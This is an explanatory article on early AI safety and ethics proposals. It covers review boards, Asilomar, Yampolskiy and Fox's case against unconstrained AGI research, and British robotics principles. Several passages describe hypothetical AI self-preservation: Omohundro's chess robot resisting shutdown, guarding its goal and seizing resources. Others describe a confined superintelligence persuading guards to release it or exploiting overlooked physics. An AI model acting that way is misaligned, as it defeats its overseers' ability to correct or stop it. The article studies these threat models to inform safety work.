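# Early ethical and safety frameworks for artificial intelligence research

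## What was AI research like around 2010, and how was risky research reviewed?

Early ethical and safety frameworks for artificial intelligence research were proposals for deciding which AI projects were too dangerous to proceed without review, and who should review them. Computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and roboticists wrote most of them between about 2009 and 2014. Some wanted committees to screen research before it began. Others favored professional principles, mathematical proofs of safety, treaties between states, or more money for safety work. Much of this work concerned machines that nobody yet knew how to build. The writers drew on arrangements that medicine and biology had set up decades earlier for their own hazardous research.

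### The field and its people

Almost all the AI in use around 2010 was narrow AI, meaning that each system was built for one kind of task. A spellchecker, for example, could not learn to sort mail. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) gave the software behind trading systems, video games and fraud detection as examples. Yampolskiy and Fox's *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, one of the period's main arguments for restricting AI research, added mail sorting and spellchecking.

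Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human or greater ability across most intellectual tasks. Researchers had pursued it since the field began, but by around 2010 it took up "only a fraction of the field's efforts", according to Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?*. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that AI scientists openly called their progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace", given their earlier hopes. But they also saw real-world applications spreading faster, and ready-made toolkits giving developers outside the research community access to AI methods.

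The change that led to today's systems came in the middle of the period. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) dates it to 2012, when better hardware let researchers scale up neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of examples and had existed in small form for decades. Many of the early proposals were written before then, by people reasoning about advanced AI in the abstract, with no large language model to examine.

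The people who worked on AGI directly formed a small community with its own conference. Baum and the two Goertzels surveyed 21 attendees at the 2009 meeting in Washington, DC. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that a machine would pass a Turing test (passing for a human in conversation) by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Assuming $100 billion in new funding moved the dates by only a few years. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) reported median dates of 2028 for a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Both samples were tiny and consisted of people already interested in the question, so they are poor evidence about when AGI would arrive. They are better evidence that this community thought AGI was probably decades off, though quite possibly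 within the lifetimes of people then working on it.

Four organisations come up repeatedly in the debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI himself. The institute later switched to studying the dangers of such AI, and then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Joshua Fox was one of its research associates when he wrote with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival, including advanced AI, and other large questions about the human future.

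The other two were much closer to the mainstream. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, convened the panel that Horvitz and Selman chaired. Two of the UK research councils, which distribute public money for academic research, brought experts together in 2010 to draft principles for robotics.

### The terms of the debate

Bostrom, quoted by Burden, defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The definition leaves open how it might come about, but the usual account is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one in turn. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would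 also surpass them at designing machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Yampolskiy and Fox put the argument in more practical terms. They argued that once human engineers bring an AI up to roughly their own level, it can carry on their work on its software, and it can add hardware too if it runs on ordinary computers. It would have reason to do both, since greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. There was much dispute over whether each generation of AI would make the next easier to build, and most of the AAAI panel doubted it. The answer affects when society can intervene. Society can regulate the finished product if AI improves slowly and in public view, but if it improves quickly and out of sight, the last chance to step in is during the research itself.

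Machine ethics, the study of how to make machines that reason or act morally, was a growing academic subject by 2010. Yampolskiy and Fox complained that in most of the field's papers, researchers debated which existing school of human ethics to install in machines of human ability or below.

Philosophers also distinguish moral agents, who can be held responsible for what they do, from moral patients, whose interests count morally whether or not they can be held responsible. A young child is a moral patient but not a moral agent. The distinction matters for AI research because a machine that could suffer would be a moral patient, and an experiment might then wrong the machine as well as endanger the people around it.

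### How institutional review boards work

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. These boards were created because researchers had abused their subjects. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) begins their history with the crimes that Nazi and Japanese officials committed in the name of research. The Nuremberg Code, written in response, established the principle that a subject's voluntary consent is essential. In 1966, the physician Henry Beecher showed that abuses also occurred in ordinary clinical medicine. He described many studies in which researchers had exposed patients to undue risk, usually without telling them.

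The public then learned that researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had observed the course of syphilis in poor Black men for forty years, without safeguards for the men or outside evaluation of the study. From 1976 to 1978, a group of ethicists, physicians, laboratory scientists and lawyers developed the Belmont Report, which bases the ethics of human research on respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

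Review boards had overseen American university research since the 1970s, and in June 1991 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the regulation now known as the Common Rule. Fifteen other agencies adopted the same requirements, according to AmeriCorps (2022), the federal national service agency. HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2009), the version in force around 2010, details the review procedure.

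A researcher first writes a protocol, which by Jordan's account covers the purpose of the study, the reason for choosing the subjects, what the researchers will do with them, the consent forms, and the plans for keeping, protecting and sharing the data. Some categories of work are exempt, including studies of existing public data. A single experienced board member may approve other low-risk work, but only the full board may reject it.

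The board has at least five members, who must include a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not vote on a project in which they have a conflict of interest. The board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. If it rejects a study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher reply. It reviews each approved study at least once a year and can suspend it if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has rejected.

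To approve a study, the board must find that risks to subjects are low and reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, that subjects are chosen fairly, and that consent is properly obtained. HHS also told boards not to consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. This matters a great deal for AI, because it means an IRB considers how a study will affect its subjects but not how others may later use the results.

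The sanctions are mostly financial and professional. An agency can cut off a project's funding, and Jordan notes that a researcher who skips review may face a misconduct charge or the retraction of published papers. Yampolskiy and Fox, who admired the system, conceded that the boards had been criticized and had limited formal power, but judged that the boards had still managed to regulate experimental practice.

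### Asilomar and the biosafety committees

Biologists built their system around a different worry, that something dangerous might escape from the laboratory. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms. They usually copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Several scientists who heard about this at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to act, and the academy turned to the biochemist Paul Berg.

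In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities they lacked. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile science would suffer. Many colleagues protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every researcher observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

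In February 1975, about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, met at Asilomar, on the California coast, to decide whether recombinant DNA research should resume. They concluded, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume under safeguards. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) stated the governing principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

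They described four levels of risk. Minimal-risk work needed little more than lab coats and a ban on eating and smoking. Low-risk work added restricted access and safety cabinets for procedures likely to produce a spray. Moderate-risk work called for gloves and negative air pressure, so that air flows into the room. High-risk work needed airlocks, a change of clothes and a shower on the way out. Researchers were also to use bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would be less dangerous. They said a few experiments should not be done yet, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

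Berg and colleagues urged caution because little was known about the hazards. They called their risk ratings provisional and said that standards should be stricter at the start and change with experience. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. These set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the lab.

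Legislators proposed various laws, but none passed. The guidelines worked because scientists felt bound by them and because NIH funded the great majority of the research and could withdraw its money. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal. In arguments about AI, people can cite that outcome as evidence either that caution did little harm or that the fear was misplaced from the start.

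Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) apply these guidelines locally. They review genetic and other hazardous biological research by level of risk, and each has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The committee first considers which of four risk groups the organism or toxin falls into, based on how likely and how severe the harm would be, and then decides what containment the laboratory needs. The kind of experiment determines who must approve it. According to Jordan's summary of the rules, making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need to fight it requires approval from both the committee and the NIH director. Testing a modified microbe on live animals may need only the committee's approval. For some work with genetically altered rodents, the researcher only has to notify the committee when the work starts, and buying such rodents is exempt.

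In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, which would still centre on the local committees (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

### The gap

AI researchers were well aware of the biologists' 1975 meeting at Asilomar, and the AAAI panel met there in February 2009 partly for the symbolism. Horvitz and Selman noted, however, that the biologists had faced an urgent problem and a moratorium, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". The 2009 meeting produced no AI guidelines comparable to the biologists' containment levels.

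If an American university group had set out in 2010 to write a program that could improve its own code, in the hope of reaching AGI, no IRB would have reviewed the project. IRBs review research on human subjects, and this project would have had none. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher collects data, either by interacting with that person or by obtaining private information that identifies them. If the group had later invited volunteers to talk to the program, an IRB would have asked whether the volunteers were at risk, but would have had to disregard what the program might do to everyone else. A biosafety committee does consider danger to the public, but only from biological material.

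A company would have had even more freedom, because the Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the biosafety guidelines cover all recombinant DNA work at an organisation that takes NIH money for such work, including projects that NIH doesn't fund. Organisations that take no such money can choose whether to follow them. A funder might decline to pay for an AI project and an employer might cancel it, but neither had a duty to assess its safety first. An AI project with no human subjects and no biological agents didn't need approval from any review committee. Yampolskiy and Fox pointed to both IRBs and Asilomar when they proposed boards to review AI research.

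## Why did some researchers call unrestricted AGI research unethical?

Since no committee had to approve an AGI project, the decision to start one rested with the researchers and whoever paid them. Roman Yampolskiy argued that starting one was wrong. He presented his case at a conference in 2011, and it appeared in print two years later as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (Yampolskiy, 2013). Yampolskiy and Fox published an expanded version in 2012. Neither paper numbers its premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

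1. Other fields ban or restrict research that endangers people, including some experiments on human subjects and the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.
2. An AGI could solve problems of every kind and improve itself, so it could come to outperform people in any domain.
3. Unless its designers built its goals around human welfare, such a machine would take resources that people need to live.
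4. Rules, laws and punishments cannot restrain something far more powerful than the people who impose them.

Yampolskiy and Fox concluded that AGI research "without careful safety design in advance" is unethical. They called research on narrow AI, such as mail sorters, "certainly ethical" because these systems cannot redesign themselves or outdo people at everything. They also argued for restraint because an AGI might be able to suffer.

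The comparison with other fields shows that societies sometimes restrict research, but not how dangerous a project must be before anyone should stop it. Neither paper gives a probability of catastrophe or a level of risk above which research becomes wrong. Yampolskiy and Fox simply wrote that machines without the right goals "will come to destroy humanity". A reader who put the chance at one in a billion could accept every precedent from medicine and weapons control and still see no reason to stop, though they might well accept Yampolskiy and Fox's conclusion if they put it at one in ten. The case for restricting research therefore depends mostly on the claims about self-improvement, goals and control.

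### How the claim changed

Yampolskiy was blunter in the 2011 version, where he headed the key section "AGI Research Is Unethical" and made a possible exception only for work on safety and control. The 2012 version changed the heading to "Unconstrained AI Research is Unethical" and added the condition about safety design.

The claim about what researchers may do therefore softened. A team that designed for safety first could build an AGI in good conscience, and Yampolskiy and Fox looked forward to the benefits of a superintelligence with the right goals. But this permission had little practical value at the time, because they preferred mathematically provable safety and admitted that nobody could yet prove that a self-improving system would keep its goals.

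In 2011 Yampolskiy expected machines to compete with people and eventually dominate them. But a year later he and Fox wrote that the risk was "extinction, not domination". They reasoned that a machine of roughly human ability might find it useful to control people, but a far more capable one would have no use for them and would use up the resources people need to survive.

### Why expect harm from a machine without hostile aims?

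The claim about self-improvement came from I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the dangers and proposed remedies, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) described two other ways AGI could gain power quickly. By the time someone wrote the software, there might be enough computers to run thousands or millions of copies at once. Or a machine that thought at human speed could design a faster computer for itself, design the next one in less time, and continue until it reached physical limits.

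They also explained why slow early progress might mislead people. Suppose AI does its share of AI research almost instantly, so only the human share takes time. Automating half the work then doubles the speed. Cutting the human share from half to 1% makes the work another fifty times faster. (Sotala and Yampolskiy put this last increase at ninety-nine times, but the correct figure is fifty.) Researchers could see modest gains for years and then have very little time to react.

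The claim that AGI would take resources from people comes mainly from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted". He illustrated them with a chess-playing robot in a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

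The robot's only goal is to play and win chess games, and it is powerful enough to plan its actions in the world. Nobody programmed it to survive or acquire resources, but it will try to do both because they help it play chess. It will act to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it could then play no more chess. It will try to rewrite itself with faster algorithms, which would improve all its later games. It will guard its goal, because if someone changed it, its future self would stop pursuing chess. It will also acquire more energy, matter and computing power to help it play, with no built-in concern about whom it hurts.

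Omohundro also had a theoretical reason for expecting this from very different designs. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. In economics, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. An agent that departs from this pattern can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could pay for a series of moves and end up back where they started with less money. In markets and in evolution, competitors punish only the mistakes they notice. Omohundro argued that a system able to inspect its own code would try to find and remove all of them, and so would behave more and more like the economist's rational agent, whatever its original design.

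Not everyone accepted the step from chess programs to dangerous machines. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, called a Vox article that drew on these ideas "misguided". An ordinary chess program does seem a poor example, because it searches through legal moves, and seizing another computer isn't one. Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that model the wider world and choose among actions in it. An AGI could do that more or less by definition, but the theorem about rational agents doesn't settle whether it would pursue one fixed goal so relentlessly.

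In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. A very intelligent machine therefore might not realize that harming people is wrong. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, a machine could be a superb planner and devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a machine might lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp them.

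Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, for example, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible and does not show that engineers are likely to build a bad one, although Bostrom thought a goal like counting sand would be easier to program than anything resembling human values. He was also more cautious than Omohundro about the drives, claiming only that many intelligent agents would probably seek things like self-preservation. He noted that an agent might change its own goals, for instance to convince a trading partner that it would keep a promise.

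Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to think that designers would get the goals wrong even if they tried to get them right. He argued that human values are many and tangled, and that leaving out just one could ruin the result. A machine designed to promote happiness but not novelty might fill the solar system with minds that repeat a single perfect experience forever. Yampolskiy and Fox similarly imagined a machine that maximizes happiness by electrically stimulating the pleasure centers of people's brains. Both examples assume that the machine pursues its goal to the extreme and that nobody can correct it along the way. If people could correct it, a rough approximation of human values might be good enough to start with.

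The ethical case against unrestricted AGI research depended heavily on the claim that a superintelligence could not be reliably controlled. Yampolskiy and Fox considered confining an AI to sealed hardware and letting it answer only questions whose answers could not be used to trick people. For example, a scientist with two equally promising cancer treatments could ask which to test first. A wrong answer would waste three years, but the scientist would have developed both treatments, and the reply would be too short to hide a message in. Even so, Yampolskiy and Fox regarded confinement as a stopgap, because a superintelligence might persuade people to release it or exploit a physical effect its guards had overlooked.

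### What was wrong with machine ethics?

Yampolskiy subtitled his paper "Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach". He argued that no single ethical code could satisfy everyone, because people disagree about ethics, and that a machine as moral as a person would still do some immoral things.

Yampolskiy and Fox also criticized the "moral Turing test" that some researchers had proposed, which a machine passes if it can predict how people answer moral questions. They pointed out that a machine could pass without any motive to act on the answers. They rejected fixed rules too, such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey orders and protect itself, in that order of priority. Asimov needed his laws to fail in interesting ways because he was writing stories. Real rules would also fail, because nobody can write one for every situation and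 a machine smarter than the people who wrote them could find the loopholes.

They wanted machines that are stable and safe by design, rather than machines that weigh moral questions and reach uncertain conclusions. In a MIRI interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy later compared this approach to product liability. The engineer checks whether the system follows its specification, and the system never judges its owners. For example, a drone may find possible targets, but a person must decide whether to fire. He warned that a machine with power over life and death would be an "immortal dictator" whom nobody could punish.

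The criticism is stronger against the methods of machine ethics than against its aim. Yampolskiy and Fox said that constraints on a superintelligence would fail and that it "must want to cooperate". They therefore needed a goal system that reflects the whole range of human values. Anyone who builds one has to decide what those values are and what to do when they conflict, which machine ethicists had already been arguing about. Muehlhauser said in the interview that the two approaches complemented each other, because fully autonomous machines with general intelligence would have to want what people want.

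### Would a shared legal system be enough?

The economist Robin Hanson thought people were worrying too much about what robots would value. In October 2009, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for a place where they could prosper and where the law protected them from theft and violence, and would hardly consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thought people should judge future robots the same way. While robots are about as capable as people, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once robots are vastly more capable, he thought, people will have little to sell and, like retirees, will mainly need others to respect their property.

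Yampolskiy quoted this at length and with approval in 2011, and asked for machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding". By 2012 he had partly changed his mind. He and Fox still thought law and trade might be enough to keep machines near human level safe, particularly ones with humanlike minds, but they called Hanson's extension of the idea to superhuman machines "incorrect". People obey the law partly because they fear punishment and partly because they gain from cooperation. A much more powerful AI could evade the police and would need nothing people had to offer.

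The disagreement comes largely from different assumptions about how many powerful AIs there will be. Yampolskiy and Fox pictured a single intelligence stronger than the whole state. Hanson pictured a society of robots that need law to keep the peace among themselves, and he hoped that the same law would protect people. A robot whose own property depends on the courts has a reason not to undermine them. But robots could keep strict rules among themselves and leave people out. They would not expect to become human, so they would lack the motive of young people who respect the savings of the old because they expect to be old one day.

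Sotala and Yampolskiy also argued that trade protects the weaker party only while that party earns enough to live on. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. Every horse could have stayed in work at some lower wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. They added that machines could ruin people legally, by selling them addictive products or talking them into one bad bargain after another. And if machines became too powerful for people to police, other machines would have to do it, and those machines would already need to respect human interests. A legal system therefore could not replace safe design, though Hanson's proposal still looks reasonable for a period when no AI is much stronger than the institutions around it.

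### Four grounds for doing nothing

Sotala and Yampolskiy also asked what would justify ignoring AGI risk altogether. They found that doing so would be reasonable for anyone confident that AGI is very remote, that it would pose no major risk, that little useful work is possible yet, or that it would not matter if AGI destroyed humanity.

Many scientists, including Gordon Moore and Steven Pinker, thought AGI was remote, and the AAAI panel was skeptical about the risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy responded that experts disagreed too widely for anyone to be sure AGI was near or far. They compared AGI to asteroid impacts, which people think are worth studying even though a pessimistic estimate of one civilization-threatening impact every hundred thousand years gives a chance of only about 0.1% per century. Yudkowsky noted in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) that concern about superintelligence does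 not depend on its being close.

Those who saw no major risk often doubted that superintelligence was possible. Drew McDermott knew of no good example of an algorithm that anyone could improve indefinitely, and David Deutsch held that human minds can already reason about anything. But an AGI might not need to be superintelligent to pose a major risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that an AGI that merely thought twice as fast as a person would, other things being equal, win any timed intellectual contest. They added that many cooperating copies could gain great economic and political influence.

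The researchers argued that it was not too early for useful work, because research might show whole classes of AGI design to be unsafe, and people should learn this before investing heavily in those designs.

A few writers held that human extinction might not matter. Hugo de Garis, for instance, thought that more intelligent machines would be worthy successors in a galaxy with hundreds of billions of stars. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited Bostrom's reply that such machines might not be conscious and might have no humor, love, friendship or art. They added that humanity could change a great deal for the better without anyone having to die.

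These replies are a good argument for studying AGI risk, but a weaker one for restricting AGI research. The asteroid comparison, for example, supports paying some astronomers to watch the sky, which takes little away from the rest of science. A ban on AGI research would be a much greater sacrifice, since it would also delay any benefits. To justify a ban, supporters would have to show that the danger is fairly likely, and that a restriction would reduce it rather than just move the work elsewhere.

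### Yampolskiy's later position

In 2011 and 2012, Yampolskiy presented safe self-improving AI as a grand challenge for engineers. By the time of his interview with MIRI, he had become much more pessimistic. "I think fully autonomous machines can never be safe," he said, "and so should not be constructed." He argued that nobody can program human values into a machine, because those values are inconsistent and keep changing. Even if someone managed it, nobody could prove that a system smarter than its makers would keep following those values as it learned and rewrote itself. In his view, engineers could at best show that it was probably safe.

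Yampolskiy also expected an intelligent machine to examine its built-in concern for people and discard it as a bias, much as some people raised to serve God later lose their faith. Muehlhauser objected that people don't have neatly organized goals, and that a machine which valued human flourishing for its own sake would have no reason to consider that value a mistake. Yampolskiy and Fox had used the same reasoning in 2012, when they argued that a system working toward a goal would protect that goal from change. Yampolskiy answered that people were the only intelligent machines anyone could observe, and that they sometimes give up their deepest goals.

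He did not think a ban would work, however. Muehlhauser asked whether the world could refuse to build such machines, and he replied that this was conceivable but not desirable, because it would require restrictions on technology like those of the Amish or North Korea. Hardware was getting cheaper, and he would not have been surprised if the first AGI was built in somebody's garage. He thought confinement and safety engineering could at best delay the danger. He also hoped that more researchers would recognize the danger and put less effort into building AGI, as had happened for a time with human cloning.

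In their survey, he and Sotala were less bleak. They recommended regulation and confinement for the medium term, and for the long term they favored work on machines that learn human values or have humanlike minds. The interview is harder to reconcile with the 2012 paper, in which Yampolskiy and Fox said that AGI research could be ethical if safety design came first. If no design can make a fully autonomous AGI safe, nobody who sets out to build one can meet that condition, and the blunter 2011 verdict applies to them.

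## What duties did mainstream AI and robotics researchers accept?

The AI scientists whom the AAAI consulted in 2008 and 2009 agreed that researchers should study how complex systems behave and prepare for misuse. They mostly doubted that machines would escape human control on a large scale, and they proposed no rule like Yampolskiy and Fox's, that nobody should build an AGI without designing for safety first. The experts who drew up principles for British robotics in 2010 were thinking mainly of robots already entering homes and factories. They held that people must answer for what their robots do and must not use them to exploit the vulnerable. Neither group told researchers to get permission before starting a project.

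### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the panel while he was president of the AAAI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun, all known for their technical work. Another member, Margaret Boden, who studied minds and machines at the University of Sussex, later helped write the British principles. Nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute was on the panel.

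In their plan for the study, Horvitz and Selman asked members to respond to fears about losing control of AI and to consider whether research needed guidelines. One of the three subgroups had "Guidelines" in its title. In their interim report of August 2009, the chairs dropped the word from the subgroup's title and proposed no guidelines.

That subgroup looked at the pace of AI and human control over it. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup thought that futurists and science-fiction writers dwelt on utopia and catastrophe and overlooked the ordinary problems of putting AI to use. It suggested that scientists tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and explain why they felt comfortable. The chairs did not give those reasons in their report, which makes the judgment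 hard to assess. One reason was probably the field's slow progress, which they mentioned elsewhere.

Panel members nevertheless agreed that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify the range of things a complex computer system might do, to reduce surprises. Some also wanted technical work to define the intelligence explosion better, separate the different forms it might take, and work out how likely and how dangerous each one was. Yampolskiy and Fox would have welcomed this work, but the panel did not make it a condition of building an AGI.

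A second subgroup, which dealt with nearer-term problems, recommended research on protecting privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and on smooth handovers between automatic and human control. It also expected that individuals, organisations or hostile governments might use AI to do harm. Horvitz and Selman imagined malware that would quietly learn about a person or an organisation over a long period and then cause damage. They knew of no such attack, but they wanted work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection to start before one happened.

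The panel was thus more cautious about misuse than about loss of control, although neither danger had yet appeared. This was partly justified, because malware and people willing to use it already existed in 2009, and those people needed only to adopt better tools, whereas large-scale loss of control required abilities that no machine had. But the argument for preparing before there is evidence of harm applies to both dangers, and it is arguably stronger for loss of control, which people might not be able to reverse.

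The third subgroup, on law and ethics, asked who would be liable if a system that chose medical treatments or military targets did something harmful that nobody had foreseen. It also discussed machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings, and recommended that AI researchers work with ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

The chairs hoped their report would be as crisp and readable as the one biologists wrote at Asilomar in 1975, and they shared its concern with scientists' social responsibility. They said the two efforts had nothing else in common, because AI faced no comparable emergency. Some panel members thought the sense of urgency about AI in 2009 came mostly from non-experts, and the chairs mentioned the forthcoming film *The Singularity Is Near*.

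### The panel's judgment in 2026

In 2014, Stanford University accepted Horvitz's proposal for a century-long program, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). According to AI100, Horvitz had found the AAAI panel's questions too large for a single study. In Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, he traced the program's roots to that panel. Every five years, a standing committee recruits researchers to answer the same questions about AI's progress and its effects on people's lives. Sheila McIlraith, who sat on the 2009 panel, now chairs the committee. Like the panel, the program studies AI and advises on it. It has no power to approve or stop research.

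The 2009 panel gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score its judgment of low risk exactly. Its description of AI progress as disappointing is out of date. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), AI's capabilities are advancing quickly, and faster than people's ability to measure and manage them. AI100's third report, published in autumn 2026, was more reserved about the technology. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) summarized it as finding that scaling, the practice of improving AI with more data and computing power, is hitting limits. Constantin also summarized it as finding that the public has had little say, which is awkward for a program whose founders wanted to reassure the public in 2009.

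Nothing like the large-scale loss of control that the panel doubted has happened, but this is weak evidence that the panel was right, because for most of the time since 2009 no AI was capable of causing one. The experts' general comfort has also gone. *Ethical principles of robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017) noted that Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk were warning about the future threat of AI by 2015. Some of the field's own leading researchers have since given similar warnings.

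The panel was probably right that the systems of 2009 posed little risk of this kind. But it was too confident about the long term, which was its subject. It wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, although nobody had yet done the research that some of its own members were asking for. Its research advice has held up much better, because ways to verify what a system will do, have it explain its behavior and defend against attacks that use AI would have been useful whoever was right about the intelligence explosion.

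### Rules for people instead of robots

In September 2010 two British funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), invited experts in technology, industry, the arts, law and social science to a retreat on robotics. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who took part, described in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) how the group came to write its principles. The councils had not asked for a document. They worried that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and they wanted the media to pay more attention to the safety of robotics. The academics wanted something to show for their time, so the group spent much of the last day writing. The participants themselves insisted that robots are not responsible under the law and that nobody should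 mislead users about what robots can do.

The group started from Asimov's Three Laws, because much of the public thought of them as the obvious way to control robots. In *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017), the formal publication of a text that had been online since 2011, they explained why the laws would not work. A robot cannot know all the ways a person might come to harm, and it cannot obey every order when even people misunderstand instructions. More importantly, Asimov addressed his laws to the wrong party. People design and use robots, so people should be the ones who have to follow the rules. The group proposed five:

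1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans are responsible for what robots do. As far as is practicable, they should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with people's rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and designers should use processes that make them safe and secure.
4. Nobody should design a robot to deceive and exploit vulnerable users. People should be able to find out that it is a machine.
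5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Bryson described the first three rules as corrections of Asimov's laws. The group told people not to make robots for killing, and replaced the robot's duty to obey with a duty on people to keep robots within the law. Bryson held that a robot has no self to protect, so the third rule protects people from badly made robots.

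Boden and colleagues explained in their commentary what the rules would mean in practice. A robot that looks after a frail person might usefully send information to a hospital around the clock, but its designers would have to weigh this against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment. They might add an off-switch, and they should limit how long anyone keeps the data. Under the third rule, the group wanted robots to have public standards and tests, as toys and household appliances do, including tests of how well a robot resists hackers. An early draft allowed owners to build in means of self-defense, such as a device that gives thieves an electric shock. The group removed this provision, although they thought existing law might allow such devices.

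The fourth rule was the hardest to word. The group accepted that a robot toy could comfort someone who couldn't keep a pet, and that it might be good for a robot to seem intelligent. But they worried that a manufacturer might wait until a family was attached to the toy and then claim that it had needs that cost money to satisfy. They based the fifth rule on car registration. Britain has an official register of who is responsible for each car, and an injured person could use a similar register for robots to find out whom to approach for compensation.

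In 2009, two American researchers, Robin Murphy and David Woods, rewrote Asimov's laws. Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018) reprints their version. The first law forbids people from deploying a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics". The second requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles. For example, a hospital robot might take instructions from a nurse that it would refuse from a visitor. The third lets a robot protect itself as long as it can hand over control smoothly and still satisfies the other two laws.

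Murphy and Woods demanded more than the British group in one respect, because they required robots to meet professional standards, which can be stricter than the law. They also paid more attention to sudden handovers from machine to person, a common cause of trouble with automated systems. The British group said more about deception, privacy and weapons. Both sets of rules place the duty on the people who build and deploy the machine, and neither requires a robot to make moral judgments.

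### Duties in research itself

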